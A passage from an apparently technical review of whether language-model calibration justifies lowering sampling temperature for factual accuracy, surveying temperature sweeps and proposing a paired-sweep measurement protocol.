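More recent models also retain some information about correctness. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) studied systems that pass a question to a stronger model when a weaker one is unsure. On MMLU, GPT-4o mini gave a confidence of 1.0 on 45.7 per cent of questions and GPT-4o on 22.7 per cent. After a correction fitted on labelled data, GPT-4o's expected calibration error was at most 4.8 per cent on every benchmark. Medical questions were harder, with an average calibration error of 7.4 per cent across models.

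The corrected confidences helped avoid errors. If a system refused all questions with a confidence below 0.9, for example, its error rate on the rest fell to roughly 10 per cent or less. This works only if the original confidences contain some information about which answers are wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh whose title states a similar conclusion, that chat models' probabilities are miscalibrated but still predict correctness on multiple-choice questions.

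These results mostly concern ranking between questions, but the choice of temperature depends on how a model ranks the possible answers to a single question. A model could separate easy questions from hard ones and still prefer the wrong answer on many of the hard ones. The temperature repair by Kadavath and colleagues and the equal exam scores of the two GPT-4 versions are more relevant, but neither measures how a model ranks answers to an open factual question.

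### Training models to report their confidence

Since post-training tends to damage calibration, researchers have tried to build calibration into it. Most of the recent methods train the model to write down a confidence along with its answer. A common reward subtracts the squared error used in the Brier score. If the model states a confidence s and the answer is correct with probability a, the expected penalty is

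(s − a)² + a(1 − a)

The expected squared error is smallest when the stated confidence s equals the accuracy a. For a model that is right 60 per cent of the time, it is 0.24 at a stated confidence of 0.6 and about 0.36 at 0.95.

*CALIBER* (2026) applies penalties of this kind to two estimates, one that the model states before reasoning and one after. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reads a confidence for each token of a solution from the critic, a network that learns to predict the reward during training. In the examples shown, this confidence falls where the reasoning contradicts itself and rises where the model verifies a step.

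Researchers disagree about whether improving calibration reduces accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing calibration methods reduced accuracy and attributes this to a conflict between the two aims. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies a different obstacle, which is that models output a narrow range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. Because they then learn only from their own responses, they rarely produce other values. The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, samples several responses to each training question, then fine-tunes the model on confidence targets that combine the success rate on the question with the correctness of each response. Across five reinforcement learning methods, applying CalibSFT first improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers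 without reducing accuracy.

*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) trains a model using the difference between its estimate of success before it acts and a verifier's later assessment. The paper reports better calibration and task performance at several model sizes, both on single questions and on a multi-turn task.

Training a model to state its confidence accurately does not necessarily calibrate the probabilities used for sampling. The stated confidence is a number that the model writes, whereas temperature acts on the probabilities of all its tokens. A model could answer "Canberra" with a token probability of 0.99 and still state a well-calibrated confidence of 60 per cent. If the reward also includes correctness, training continues to push the answer probabilities towards 0 and 1. These methods may help users decide when to trust an answer, but they do not support the argument that token calibration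 justifies a low temperature.

### Sampling from a requested distribution

In the random-number experiment described earlier, Baldelli and colleagues test whether a model's outputs follow a distribution that the user requests. This is also called calibration, but it does not measure whether the outputs are true.

Two methods train a model to generate numbers from a requested distribution. The first calculates the correct probability of every possible next token in a number and trains the model to match those probabilities. The second draws many numbers from the distribution and trains the model on them in the ordinary way. The effect of both methods carried over to open-ended requests, such as naming a random city, where the trained models spread their probability over 10 to 100 times as many first tokens as before.

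Spreading probability widely helps a model choose a random city but hurts it when it has to name Australia's capital. Lowering the temperature does the reverse, hurting the first task and helping the second. For example, if a user asks for heads 70 per cent of the time and a model complies exactly at T = 1, it will produce heads 84 per cent of the time at T = 0.5. How well a model follows a requested distribution therefore doesn't show which temperature suits factual questions.

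### Token probabilities in deployed models

Most people use post-trained models, for which calibration is least assured. Their token probabilities depend on wording as well as correctness, and post-training influences which of several equivalent wordings is more probable. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined an open reward model, which scores responses during preference training. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, answers expressing certainty 0.82, and answers expressing doubt −1.86. Training a model to raise these scores would make "I think it's Canberra" less probable than "Canberra", whatever the model's chance of being right. Even at the maximum temperature, the language models in the study favoured expressions of certainty over expressions of doubt.

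Written reasoning causes a further problem. Suppose a model's reasoning concludes that Australia's capital is Canberra in 60 per cent of runs and Sydney in 40 per cent, and the model then repeats that conclusion as its final answer with a probability of 0.99. Even in the runs that end in Sydney, the final token has a probability of 0.99, because it reflects only the answer's agreement with the reasoning. The uncertainty about the fact lies in the earlier tokens. Lowering the temperature only for the final answer would therefore change almost nothing. Lowering it throughout would change which line of reasoning the model follows, but neither the final token's probability nor its calibration shows whether that would make the answer more accurate.

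## How much temperature changes factual accuracy in experiments

Researchers can test directly whether a lower temperature makes answers more accurate by asking the same questions at several temperatures and scoring the answers. The published results of these temperature sweeps appear to conflict. Several sweeps found almost no effect, but in one, small models lost more than 60 per cent of their accuracy.

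One reason to expect temperature to have little effect is that many false answers are the model's most probable answers. If a model assigns Sydney a probability of 0.95 as Australia's capital, it will usually output Sydney at almost any ordinary temperature, and lowering the temperature only removes the rare samples that are correct.

The gap in accuracy between greedy decoding and sampling is at most the share of samples that differ from the greedy answer, because two identical answers are either both right or both wrong. If a model repeats its greedy answer in 95 per cent of samples at T = 1, switching to greedy decoding can raise or lower accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

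Pawar and colleagues found in their detection tests that samples often agree on false answers too. A lower temperature would rarely have prevented those errors.

### Sweeps that found little effect

In 2024, Renze and Guven tested nine widely used models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on multiple-choice questions from ten standard problem sets. Each model reasoned step by step and answered 100 questions ten times at each temperature from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. None showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. They also tested GPT-3.5 on a 1,000-question exam and again found no significant change (p = 0.40). If temperature had no effect, differences at least this large would arise by chance 40 per cent of the time.

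This null result is less precise than it looks. The test treats the scores at each temperature as if they came from different questions, although every temperature used the same ones. Seven of the nine models had p-values above 0.95, and a value that high should come up by chance only once in twenty tests. Differences between questions probably hid any difference between temperatures. Accuracy fell slightly in most models as the temperature rose, and the test could easily have missed a real decline of a point or two. Also, most of the questions test reasoning or reading, and only the medical and science sets depend mainly on recalled facts.

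*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) provides more relevant evidence because it tests newer models on hard factual questions. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. In each conversation, a second language model asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite a source for every factual claim. A judge model then looks up the sources, reading the full text where necessary, and counts a claim as hallucinated if its source does not exist or does not support it. For programming, the judge instead checks each whole response for invented packages and functions.

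The table gives the hallucination rates of the two models that Fan and colleagues ran at more than one temperature, without web search.

| Hallucination rate, per cent | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, T = 0 | 67.7 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 59.2 | 77.1 |
| GLM-4.7, T = 0.6 | 64.6 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 60.3 | 77.2 |
| GLM-4.7, T = 1 | 69.4 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
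| Claude Opus 4.5, T = 0 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, T = 1 | 46.1 | 82.2 | 84.7 | 25.2 | 59.6 |

The average hallucination rates barely change with temperature, and the two models' averages move in opposite directions. The largest change within a column is in GLM-4.7's legal answers, but their hallucination rate is lowest at T = 0.6, which doesn't support choosing the lowest temperature either. Each figure outside programming is based on at most 1,500 claims from 100 conversations. The difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.9 points even if the claims were independent, which claims from the same conversation are not. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect of one or two points, but it is unlikely to have missed an effect of ten points.

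These results fit the first-choice explanation well. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60 per cent at T = 0, where random sampling cannot cause errors. Web search, which changes the information available to the model, roughly halved that rate to 30.2 per cent.

Fan and colleagues could not vary the temperature of the GPT-5 models they tested because OpenAI did not let users set it, and they left the Gemini 3 models at the default of 1.0 because Google strongly recommends it. Google warns that a lower setting can cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. Users of models like these either cannot follow the common advice to lower the temperature for factual work or would go against the developer's advice by doing so.

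In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested an eight-billion-parameter model at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning to forecast events, such as which stadium will host a football match. The model answered 296 questions ten times at each temperature. Most prompts included news articles, and the model reasoned before giving an answer and stating its confidence.

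Accuracy stayed near 37 per cent up to about T = 1.6, varying within a 1.3-point range that chance alone could produce. It fell to 33 per cent at T = 2, where 8 per cent of the outputs contained no readable answer. If those outputs were counted as wrong, they alone would lower accuracy to about 34 per cent, so most of the drop may come from broken formatting rather than worse forecasts.

The model's forecasts were right 86 to 94 per cent of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26 to 33 per cent of the time when they did not. Forecasting differs from recalling facts, but accuracy here depended heavily on having the relevant information, which a change in temperature cannot supply.

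Sarfati and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family by making it answer without reasoning first. When its answer was wrong, the correct one was usually missing from the model's candidate answers. Letting the model reason first corrected only 4 per cent of these errors, and 72 per cent of the time the model gave the same wrong answer again.

### The sweep that found a large effect

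Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*. They asked five models short factual questions from three datasets (SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA), without giving them any documents to consult. Answers could be at most five tokens. Each model answered each question ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2, in steps of 0.2.

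Accuracy fell as the temperature rose for every model and dataset. The two smallest Llama models tested, with three and eight billion parameters, lost more than 60 per cent of their accuracy in some cases. GPT-4o-mini and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost less.

But Fastowski and colleagues chose questions on which accuracy could only fall. To measure how robust a model's factual knowledge is, they kept, for each model and dataset, 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly at T = 0, so accuracy started at essentially 100 per cent. This excluded any question that the model answered wrongly with greedy decoding but might have answered correctly with sampling.

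This selection also removed every confident error, the kind that temperature is least able to change. Removing these errors makes a well-calibrated model look underconfident, although Fastowski and colleagues describe it as a way to simulate a well-calibrated model. Suppose a calibrated model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on each of 100 questions and is right on 70 of them. If only those 70 are kept, the model is 70 per cent confident and 100 per cent correct, so it looks underconfident by 30 points.

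The experiment serves its purpose of comparing how much randomness different facts can withstand, but it does not show how much lowering the temperature improves a model's accuracy on an ordinary mix of questions.

Renze and Guven found no effect of temperature on accuracy between 0 and 1. When they ran GPT-3.5 at higher temperatures, its accuracy dropped rapidly and reached zero at around 1.6. Fastowski and colleagues contrast their own result with this study, but they incorrectly report that it found no effect between 0 and 1.6. The two studies agree that high temperatures reduce accuracy.

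### How a flat average can hide large changes

One model can produce both kinds of result, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on 50 of the questions and 0.3 on the other 50.

| Accuracy of a single draw | Questions with a correct top answer | Questions with a wrong top answer | All questions |
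|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| T = 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| T = 1 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| T = 2 | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Temperature has no effect on accuracy across all 100 questions, but raising it lowers accuracy from 100 to 60 per cent if a researcher keeps only the questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. The average covariance in the formula is zero across all the questions because more probable answers are more often correct on half of them and less often correct on the other half.

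Renze and Guven observed something similar. GPT-3.5's results differed significantly between temperatures on two of the ten problem sets, one of analytical law-school questions and one of school mathematics. A follow-up test showed that the difference came from T = 0, where the model tended to get a question right in all ten attempts or in none. At 0.1 and above, its attempts at the same question were more mixed. Accuracy on individual problems therefore changed considerably, while the average over all the problems stayed about the same.

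Gains and losses may also have offset each other in the forecasting sweep. Between T = 0.2 and T = 2, the agreement rate fell from 66 per cent to 30 per cent and the average number of distinct answers per question rose from 1.9 to 3.5, but accuracy hardly changed. Some of the added variety could come from replacing one wrong answer with another. But if the model also became less consistent on questions it usually got right, gains on questions it usually got wrong must have offset the losses there.

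Temperature can have a small average effect on accuracy for two reasons. The model may give nearly the same answer at every temperature, in which case the setting is unimportant. Or a lower temperature may make the model right more often on some questions and wrong more often on others, so that the gains and losses cancel out. In the second case, someone who asks one of those questions repeatedly would notice a large difference between temperatures that the benchmark average does not show.

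### Why accuracy collapses at high temperatures

The sweeps that went well above T = 1 all found that factual accuracy declined, though the decline began at different temperatures. The size of the vocabulary is a likely cause. A model samples from tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them unsuitable at any given step. Each unsuitable token has a tiny probability at T = 1, but raising the temperature increases all these probabilities together.

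Suppose one token is correct and 50,000 others share the remaining probability equally. The table shows how often the model picks the correct token if its probability at T = 1 is 0.95 or 0.999.

| Temperature | Correct token at 0.95 | Correct token at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 1.2 | 66% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 73% |
| 2 | 2% | 12% |

Lowering the temperature from T = 1 gains at most 5 points of accuracy here, whereas raising it to T = 2 loses nearly all of it. Real models do not spread the remaining probability evenly, so the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern resembles Renze and Guven's results for GPT-3.5, whose accuracy was stable up to T = 1 before its text became incoherent at higher temperatures. The more confident model also stays accurate at higher temperatures, which may be why larger models tolerate them better.

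*Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2025) measured this dependence on size in 12 open models with 1 to 80 billion parameters, at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9. The tasks tested causal reasoning, creativity, learning from examples in the prompt, following instructions, translation and summarisation. None required a model to recall facts without a source, so the results are only indirect evidence about factual accuracy.

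Temperature made little difference to instruction following up to about 1, but performance dropped abruptly at higher temperatures. The drop came between 1.0 and 1.3 for small models, between 1.3 and 1.6 for medium-sized ones, and between 1.6 and 1.9 for large ones. Larger models also varied less across temperatures overall. In summarisation, the largest relative variation for any model was 154 per cent among the small models, 89 per cent among the medium-sized ones and 4 per cent among the large ones. Translation was more sensitive to temperature, with a variation of 77 per cent even among the large models, and the best temperature for it was close to zero.

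In causal reasoning, by contrast, medium-sized and large models did better at T = 1.3 than at lower temperatures. The gain was small and GPT-3.5 graded the answers, so this is weak evidence for using a higher temperature. But it is another reason not to assume that the lowest temperature is always best.

Li, Sleem and colleagues then built a tool that identifies which ability a prompt mainly requires and sets the temperature that had worked best for that ability. On three language-understanding tasks, the tool raised the average accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model from 25 per cent at a fixed temperature of 1 to 49 per cent. An eight-billion-parameter model gained about one percentage point, and the larger Mixtral model gained nothing.

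The small model's large improvement came almost entirely from one task, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. At T = 1 the model scored 20 per cent on this yes-or-no task, where guessing would score about 50 per cent. A score so far below chance suggests that many of its outputs were not usable answers. Lowering the temperature of a small model may therefore raise its accuracy mainly by keeping its output readable.

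Hallucination rates in dialogue followed the same pattern, staying low and fairly stable at lower temperatures and then rising suddenly. In *HalluDial*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave models a passage of background knowledge and a conversation to continue, and detected unsupported statements with a judge model trained for the task. Even at T = 1, the models hallucinated in only about 3 to 11 per cent of turns when the earlier conversation was accurate. Supplying the facts probably leaves little uncertainty for temperature to act on, as with the forecasting questions whose articles contained the answer.

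Luo and colleagues concluded that factual applications need a carefully chosen temperature. Their results support avoiding temperatures at which hallucinations rise sharply, but provide little evidence for choosing between 0 and 0.5, which are both below that range.

### Answer length and training

Any token the model samples could introduce an error, so longer answers are more likely to contain one. If each token had a 1 per cent chance of introducing an error, a five-token answer would be error-free 95 per cent of the time and a 300-token answer only 5 per cent. This suggests that low temperatures should matter most for long text.

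Fastowski and colleagues found that, among short answers, numbers and places were less affected by higher temperatures than the names of people or groups. They suggest that names take more tokens, which gives the model more chances to go wrong. This is some evidence that answer length matters, but the type of fact changes along with the length, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

Some word changes in a long answer, such as "large" instead of "big", do not alter any facts, and one false claim does not make the others false. Temperature will therefore have a smaller measured effect when evaluators calculate the share of claims that are wrong than when they require the entire answer to be correct. This may help explain why the long, cited answers in Fan and colleagues' benchmark were no more accurate at T = 0 than at T = 1.

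Errors can still spread from one part of a conversation to another. On research questions, Fan and colleagues found that about 4 to 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. An error introduced early by random sampling could therefore have lasting effects, but so could a wrong token that the model ranks as most probable, which greedy decoding would choose every time.

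Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *DAHL*, found that low temperatures made long biomedical answers slightly more accurate. They split each answer into single statements and had a model with access to online documents judge whether each was true. They tested four base models of roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters at temperatures from 0.1 to 1, using a tenth of their 8,573 questions. Every model did best between 0.1 and 0.3, and accuracy declined slightly and steadily as the temperature rose.

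These were the only base models in the sweeps described here, which may be why the decline began at such low temperatures. Post-training has usually already sharpened a model's probabilities, so base models should gain more from a lower temperature than post-trained ones. The result fits that expectation, but testing it would require a sweep of post-trained versions of the same models.

The scoring may also have favoured low temperatures. Seo and colleagues deleted repeated sentences and noncommittal replies before counting true statements. Base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures, so their low-temperature answers may have contained fewer distinct claims, which can raise the share that are true.

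The sweeps' reported results at ordinary temperatures differ much less than their conclusions suggest. Between 0 and 1, average accuracy on a full set of questions changed by less than one point in the benchmark of Fan and colleagues, and only slightly even for the base models. Large losses appeared when researchers used temperatures well above 1, small models, or only questions that the model had answered correctly at T = 0. The evidence for avoiding high temperatures is therefore much stronger than the evidence for choosing 0.2 over 0.7.

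### Whether calibration predicts the best temperature

If calibration justifies a low temperature, then lowering the temperature should help well-calibrated models, whose probabilities match their accuracy, more reliably than poorly calibrated ones. These experiments could in principle have tested this prediction, but none of the seven sweeps compared models in this way.

Only Sarfati and colleagues measured calibration alongside accuracy, and they found the model overconfident at every temperature. Its average stated confidence stayed near 50 per cent, while about 37 per cent of its answers were correct, and the expected calibration error ranged from 0.11 to 0.15. Its confidence did not fall even as its repeated answers to the same question disagreed more.

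This experiment concerns the calibration of stated confidence, not of token probabilities. It does show that a model's stated confidence can stay almost constant while changes in temperature make its answers much less consistent. A user could not have detected this inconsistency from the confidence stated in any one answer.

Fastowski and colleagues came closer to testing token probabilities. For each question, they calculated the average entropy of the ten most likely token candidates in the correct answer. They also recorded the question's breaking temperature, the lowest setting at which fewer than half of ten samples were correct. If token probabilities predicted sensitivity to temperature well, uncertain answers should have broken at much lower temperatures than confident ones.

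Answers with higher entropy tended to break at lower temperatures, as expected, but the relationship was fairly weak. The correlation averaged −0.48 for most of the models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini, so entropy accounted for about 23 and 6 per cent of the variation in breaking temperature. The weakness may be partly due to how entropy was measured. Averaging over tokens can hide a single uncertain token that is enough to make the answer wrong, and using only the ten most likely candidates leaves out the thousands of unlikely tokens that matter at high temperatures. Many answers also never broke within the tested range.

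The study's results suggest that uncertain answers are somewhat more fragile. But because the study had already removed the wrong answers, it could not measure calibration or show whether a well-calibrated model needs a lower temperature than a poorly calibrated one.

The forecasting sweep could not have answered that question either, even with token probabilities. Up to T = 1.6, its accuracy differences were no larger than expected by chance, so there was no best temperature to predict from calibration.

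## Measurements needed before choosing a temperature

The published sweeps do not show whether calibration predicts the best temperature, so anyone who wants to justify a setting needs evidence from their own model and questions. A reliability diagram is poorly suited to this because it pools answers to different questions, while temperature only moves probability between answers to the same question.

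Suppose a model answers equal numbers of clear and misleading questions, each with two possible answers. On clear questions, it gives the answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which match how often each is correct. On misleading questions, it gives them 0.6 and 0.4, but they are correct at rates of 0.3 and 0.7.

If a researcher samples at T = 1 and pools all the answers, a fitted line shows correctness rising with log-probability. Correct answers have an average log-probability of −0.36, compared with −0.75 for wrong ones, and the AUROC is 0.72. But greedy decoding lowers accuracy from 0.64 to 0.60.

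| Temperature | Clear questions | Misleading questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Greedy | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The pooled figures look good mainly because the top answers to clear questions are both more probable and more often correct than any answer to the misleading ones. Lowering the temperature can't make use of that difference, because it only shifts probability among answers to the same question. Slight cooling still helps here because accuracy on the clear questions rises quickly at first, but further cooling mostly lowers accuracy on the misleading ones.

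A diagram with narrow bins would show the miscalibration in this example, because answers with a probability of 0.6 are correct only 30 per cent of the time, but single-number summaries hide it. The regression that Papagiannis and colleagues use to certify temperature sampling also pools data across problems, and its slope would still be positive here.

### Pooled and within-question results in real models

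*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) avoids pooling by comparing correct and wrong responses to the same question and measuring how often the correct one has higher confidence. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, use a similar measure, the within-question AUROC, and show how far it can differ from the pooled AUROC. For example, a model might answer one question correctly nine times out of ten and another once out of ten. If every response to the first question scores 1 and every response to the second scores 0, the pooled AUROC is 0.9, but the within-question AUROC is 0.5 because all responses to the same question have the same score.

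They then tested five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. One of their scores was the logit gap, the difference between the logits of the most probable and twentieth-most-probable tokens, averaged over a response. When a correct and an incorrect response came from different questions, the correct one had the larger gap 80 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when both came from the same question. The AUROC over all pairs was 0.80 because 99 per cent of them came from different questions.

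The log-probability of the top token did worse, with a within-question AUROC that averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.47 to 0.67 across models. Part of the difficulty is that averages over tokens also reflect formatting. Digits, symbols and punctuation had higher certainty than ordinary words in every model, so a response could score well just by containing more of them.

In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) found the same contrast using the probability of the whole response. Across the questions in a dataset, more probable responses were often more likely to be correct. Among 32 responses to the same prompt, the correlation was negative as often as positive, and it averaged above zero on only one of six benchmarks, a mathematics set. Changing a decoding setting usually made the output more probable but did not reliably make it more accurate.

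Neither study settles the question for factual recall. Zhou and colleagues tested reasoning problems, and Zenn and Geiping drew the 32 responses at T = 0.25, which excluded many improbable ones. Both scored individual responses, so a correct answer with many wordings could look improbable even if its total probability across those wordings was the highest.

### A measurement protocol

A suitable test needs questions with known answers that resemble those in the intended use. It has five steps:

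1. Set aside part of the questions for the final test. On the rest, sample at least 50 complete answers per question at T = 1, using the intended prompt and length limit.
2. Group the answers by meaning and grade each group as correct or wrong.
3. Estimate within-question ranking, by checking whether the groups with more probability are more often correct.
4. Check full calibration separately for each subject and level of difficulty, including the lower-ranked answers.
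5. Run a paired sweep on the questions set aside. Ask every question at every candidate temperature and compare the results question by question.

The temperature sweep directly shows which setting is most accurate because it measures the share of correct answers at each one. It requires no assumption about calibration or ranking, so someone who can do only one step should run the sweep. But the result covers only the model, prompt and questions tested, and a two-point gain in accuracy does not show which questions produced it.

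The earlier steps help explain the gain and predict whether it will carry over. If short answers are fully calibrated, for example, one can predict accuracy at any temperature from the model's probabilities alone, without knowing which answers are correct. The predicted accuracy is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability of being sampled at that temperature multiplied by its probability at T = 1. A hospital could then estimate the benefit of lowering the temperature on thousands of ungraded questions, if a smaller graded set confirmed the calibration.

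### Estimating the ranking

An answer's share of the samples is only a rough estimate of its probability. With 50 samples, the standard error is 7 percentage points for an answer with a probability of 0.5, so the samples may not show which of two answers with similar probabilities is more likely. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that agreement between samples is measured on a coarse scale that depends on the number of samples.

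The most common answer's share of the samples also tends to overestimate its probability. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5, the more common one makes up 62 per cent of ten samples on average, and 54 per cent of a hundred. A calibrated model can therefore look overconfident when there are few samples. One remedy is to find the most common answer in half of the samples and measure its share in the other half.

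For one-token answers, the covariance formula gives the effect of a small temperature change. The researcher calculates the covariance between log-probability and correctness for each question, then averages over the questions. In the opening example the average is 0.06, so lowering the temperature slightly improves accuracy, although greedy decoding does not. The researcher can also recalculate one-token probabilities at any temperature, which gives the whole accuracy curve without new samples.

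Longer answers need a different score, because temperature rescales the probabilities at every step. Differentiating the probability of a token-by-token sample gives the change in accuracy per unit of b = 1/T, starting from T = 1:

dA/db = Cov( Σ_t [log p_t + H_t], correctness )

p_t is the probability of the token sampled at step t, and H_t is the entropy of all the candidates at that step. Their sum measures how much more probable the sampled token was than the average draw.

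The correction can be large. If Mattei and Loureiro's two-token example is treated as fully calibrated, the covariance between correctness and total log-probability is 0.044, but the actual slope under ordinary temperature is 0.0085. The larger number is the slope for tempering whole answers, which ordinary temperature does not do. A study that correlates total log-probability with correctness can therefore greatly overstate how much lowering the temperature will help.

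Ranking measurements show whether lowering the temperature from T = 1 is likely to improve factual accuracy, and on which questions. They do not identify the best temperature for long answers, because sampling early tokens at a lower temperature changes which continuations the model reaches.

### Calibration by subject and difficulty

A model can be calibrated across a whole test set but miscalibrated on every subject in it. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) therefore requires calibration within groups of similar questions, such as those on one topic.

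Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on every question. In geography these answers are correct at rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and in law at rates of 0.3 and 0.7. With equal numbers of questions from each subject, the overall rates are 0.6 and 0.4, so the model is calibrated on the combined set. Switching from sampling at these probabilities to greedy decoding raises overall accuracy from 0.52 to 0.60, as the theory guarantees, but lowers accuracy in law from 0.46 to 0.30, so the combined result would be a poor guide for a law firm.

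These checks need many questions. Estimating one group's accuracy to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes up to about 100 questions, and estimating it to within 5 points takes up to about 400. Five subjects, three difficulty levels and five probability bands make 75 groups, or 7,500 questions at 100 per group. Most users will have to check fewer groups or accept wider margins.

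Researchers should define difficulty before grading, for example by how often other models answered the question correctly. If they call a question easy because the tested model got it right, that selection will make the model look miscalibrated, as happened when Fastowski and colleagues kept only correctly answered questions.

If the model is fully calibrated in every group, lowering the temperature cannot reduce accuracy on short answers from those groups. Lowering it may still be harmless if the model fails this check, because an overconfident model may still rank its answers correctly.

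### How many questions a sweep needs

A paired sweep, which tests every temperature on the same questions, can use far fewer questions than one that tests each temperature on a different set. The difference in accuracy between two temperatures depends only on the questions that are right at one and wrong at the other. For example, if switching temperature raises accuracy by two percentage points and changes the result on 10 per cent of the questions, then 6 per cent change from wrong to right and 4 per cent from right to wrong.

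For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the required number of questions is approximately

n = 7.85 × (share that change) / (difference in accuracy)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. Here n = 7.85 × 0.1 / 0.02², or about 2,000 questions, each answered once at both temperatures.

If each setting is tested on a separate set of questions, the variation between questions no longer cancels. At 60 per cent accuracy, each answer has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the two settings together have a variance of 0.48 instead of 0.1. The test then needs about 9,400 questions per setting, or 18,800 in total.

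| Questions needed in a paired sweep | 5% change | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| To detect 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| To detect 2 points | 980 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| To detect 5 points | 160 | 310 | 630 |

The samples from T = 1 help with planning because they show how often a single draw and the most common answer differ in correctness. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a study of economic simulations, gives a general formula for the benefit of pairing. The formula implies a correlation of about 0.79 between the two settings in the two-point example, so pairing cuts the required number of questions by about 79%.

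*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models by the difference in their scores on each question, and the same method works for two temperatures. It also recommends sampling several answers per question to reduce noise, and advises against changing the temperature just to get steadier scores. Repeated answers to one question are not independent, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, resamples whole questions when it calculates uncertainty. Treating 200 questions with ten answers each as 2,000 independent results would make the margin of error too small.

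Testing many temperatures can also make the best one look more accurate than it is. If ten temperatures were equally accurate, the best score would still be about 0.8 points above the average by chance, with 2,000 questions and the variation assumed above. The researcher should choose a temperature on one set of questions and confirm the gain on another.

### One response or the model's expected accuracy

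Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of calibration for a model that samples its answers. Response calibration compares the model's confidence with the correctness of one particular response. Capability calibration compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the share of correct answers it would give if asked the question indefinitely.

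The average response error and the training penalty for stated confidence both use the Brier score, so they have the same two parts: the squared gap between confidence and expected accuracy, and the variance of correctness. Yang and colleagues prove that the capability error is only the squared gap, so it is zero for a model that answers a question correctly in 60 per cent of runs and has a confidence of 0.6 each time.

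A temperature sweep compares expected accuracy, which depends on both the model and the decoding setting. The model above is right 60 per cent of the time at T = 1, but with greedy decoding it is always right or always wrong. A confidence of 0.6 therefore has a capability error of zero at T = 1, but 0.16 or 0.36 with greedy decoding.

Yang and colleagues tested three models on trivia, school mathematics and general exam questions at the developer's recommended temperature, half that temperature and a quarter of it. They estimated expected accuracy from 100 answers per question, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points for a single question. Average accuracy on each dataset changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. The table shows the trivia results. Its last column gives the root mean square change in a question's accuracy between the highest and lowest temperatures.

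| Model and temperatures | Average accuracy on TriviaQA, per cent | Change per question, points |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct: 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 | 48.8, 49.3, 49.6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B: 0.7, 0.35, 0.175 | 60.4, 61.2, 61.4 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b: 1.0, 0.5, 0.25 | 65.1, 66.3, 65.7 | 14 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that expected accuracy is stable on average and broadly robust for individual questions, but the second claim looks too strong for gpt-oss-20b. Sampling error can account for at most a quarter of that model's mean squared change, so expected accuracy on individual questions typically rose or fell by at least 12 points, even though the average barely moved.

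Changing the temperature mostly preserved the ranking of confidence estimation methods, but it sometimes changed their errors. For example, the capability error of gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence on trivia questions rose from 0.120 at T = 1 to 0.186 at T = 0.25. A confidence measure validated at one temperature therefore needs to be checked again at another.

The same data help with planning a sweep. With 100 answers per question at each setting, about 410 trivia questions would be enough to detect a two-point change in gpt-oss-20b. That takes 82,000 answers, compared with 4,000 in the earlier design with 2,000 questions. Repeated answers make sense when graded questions are scarce and computation is plentiful.

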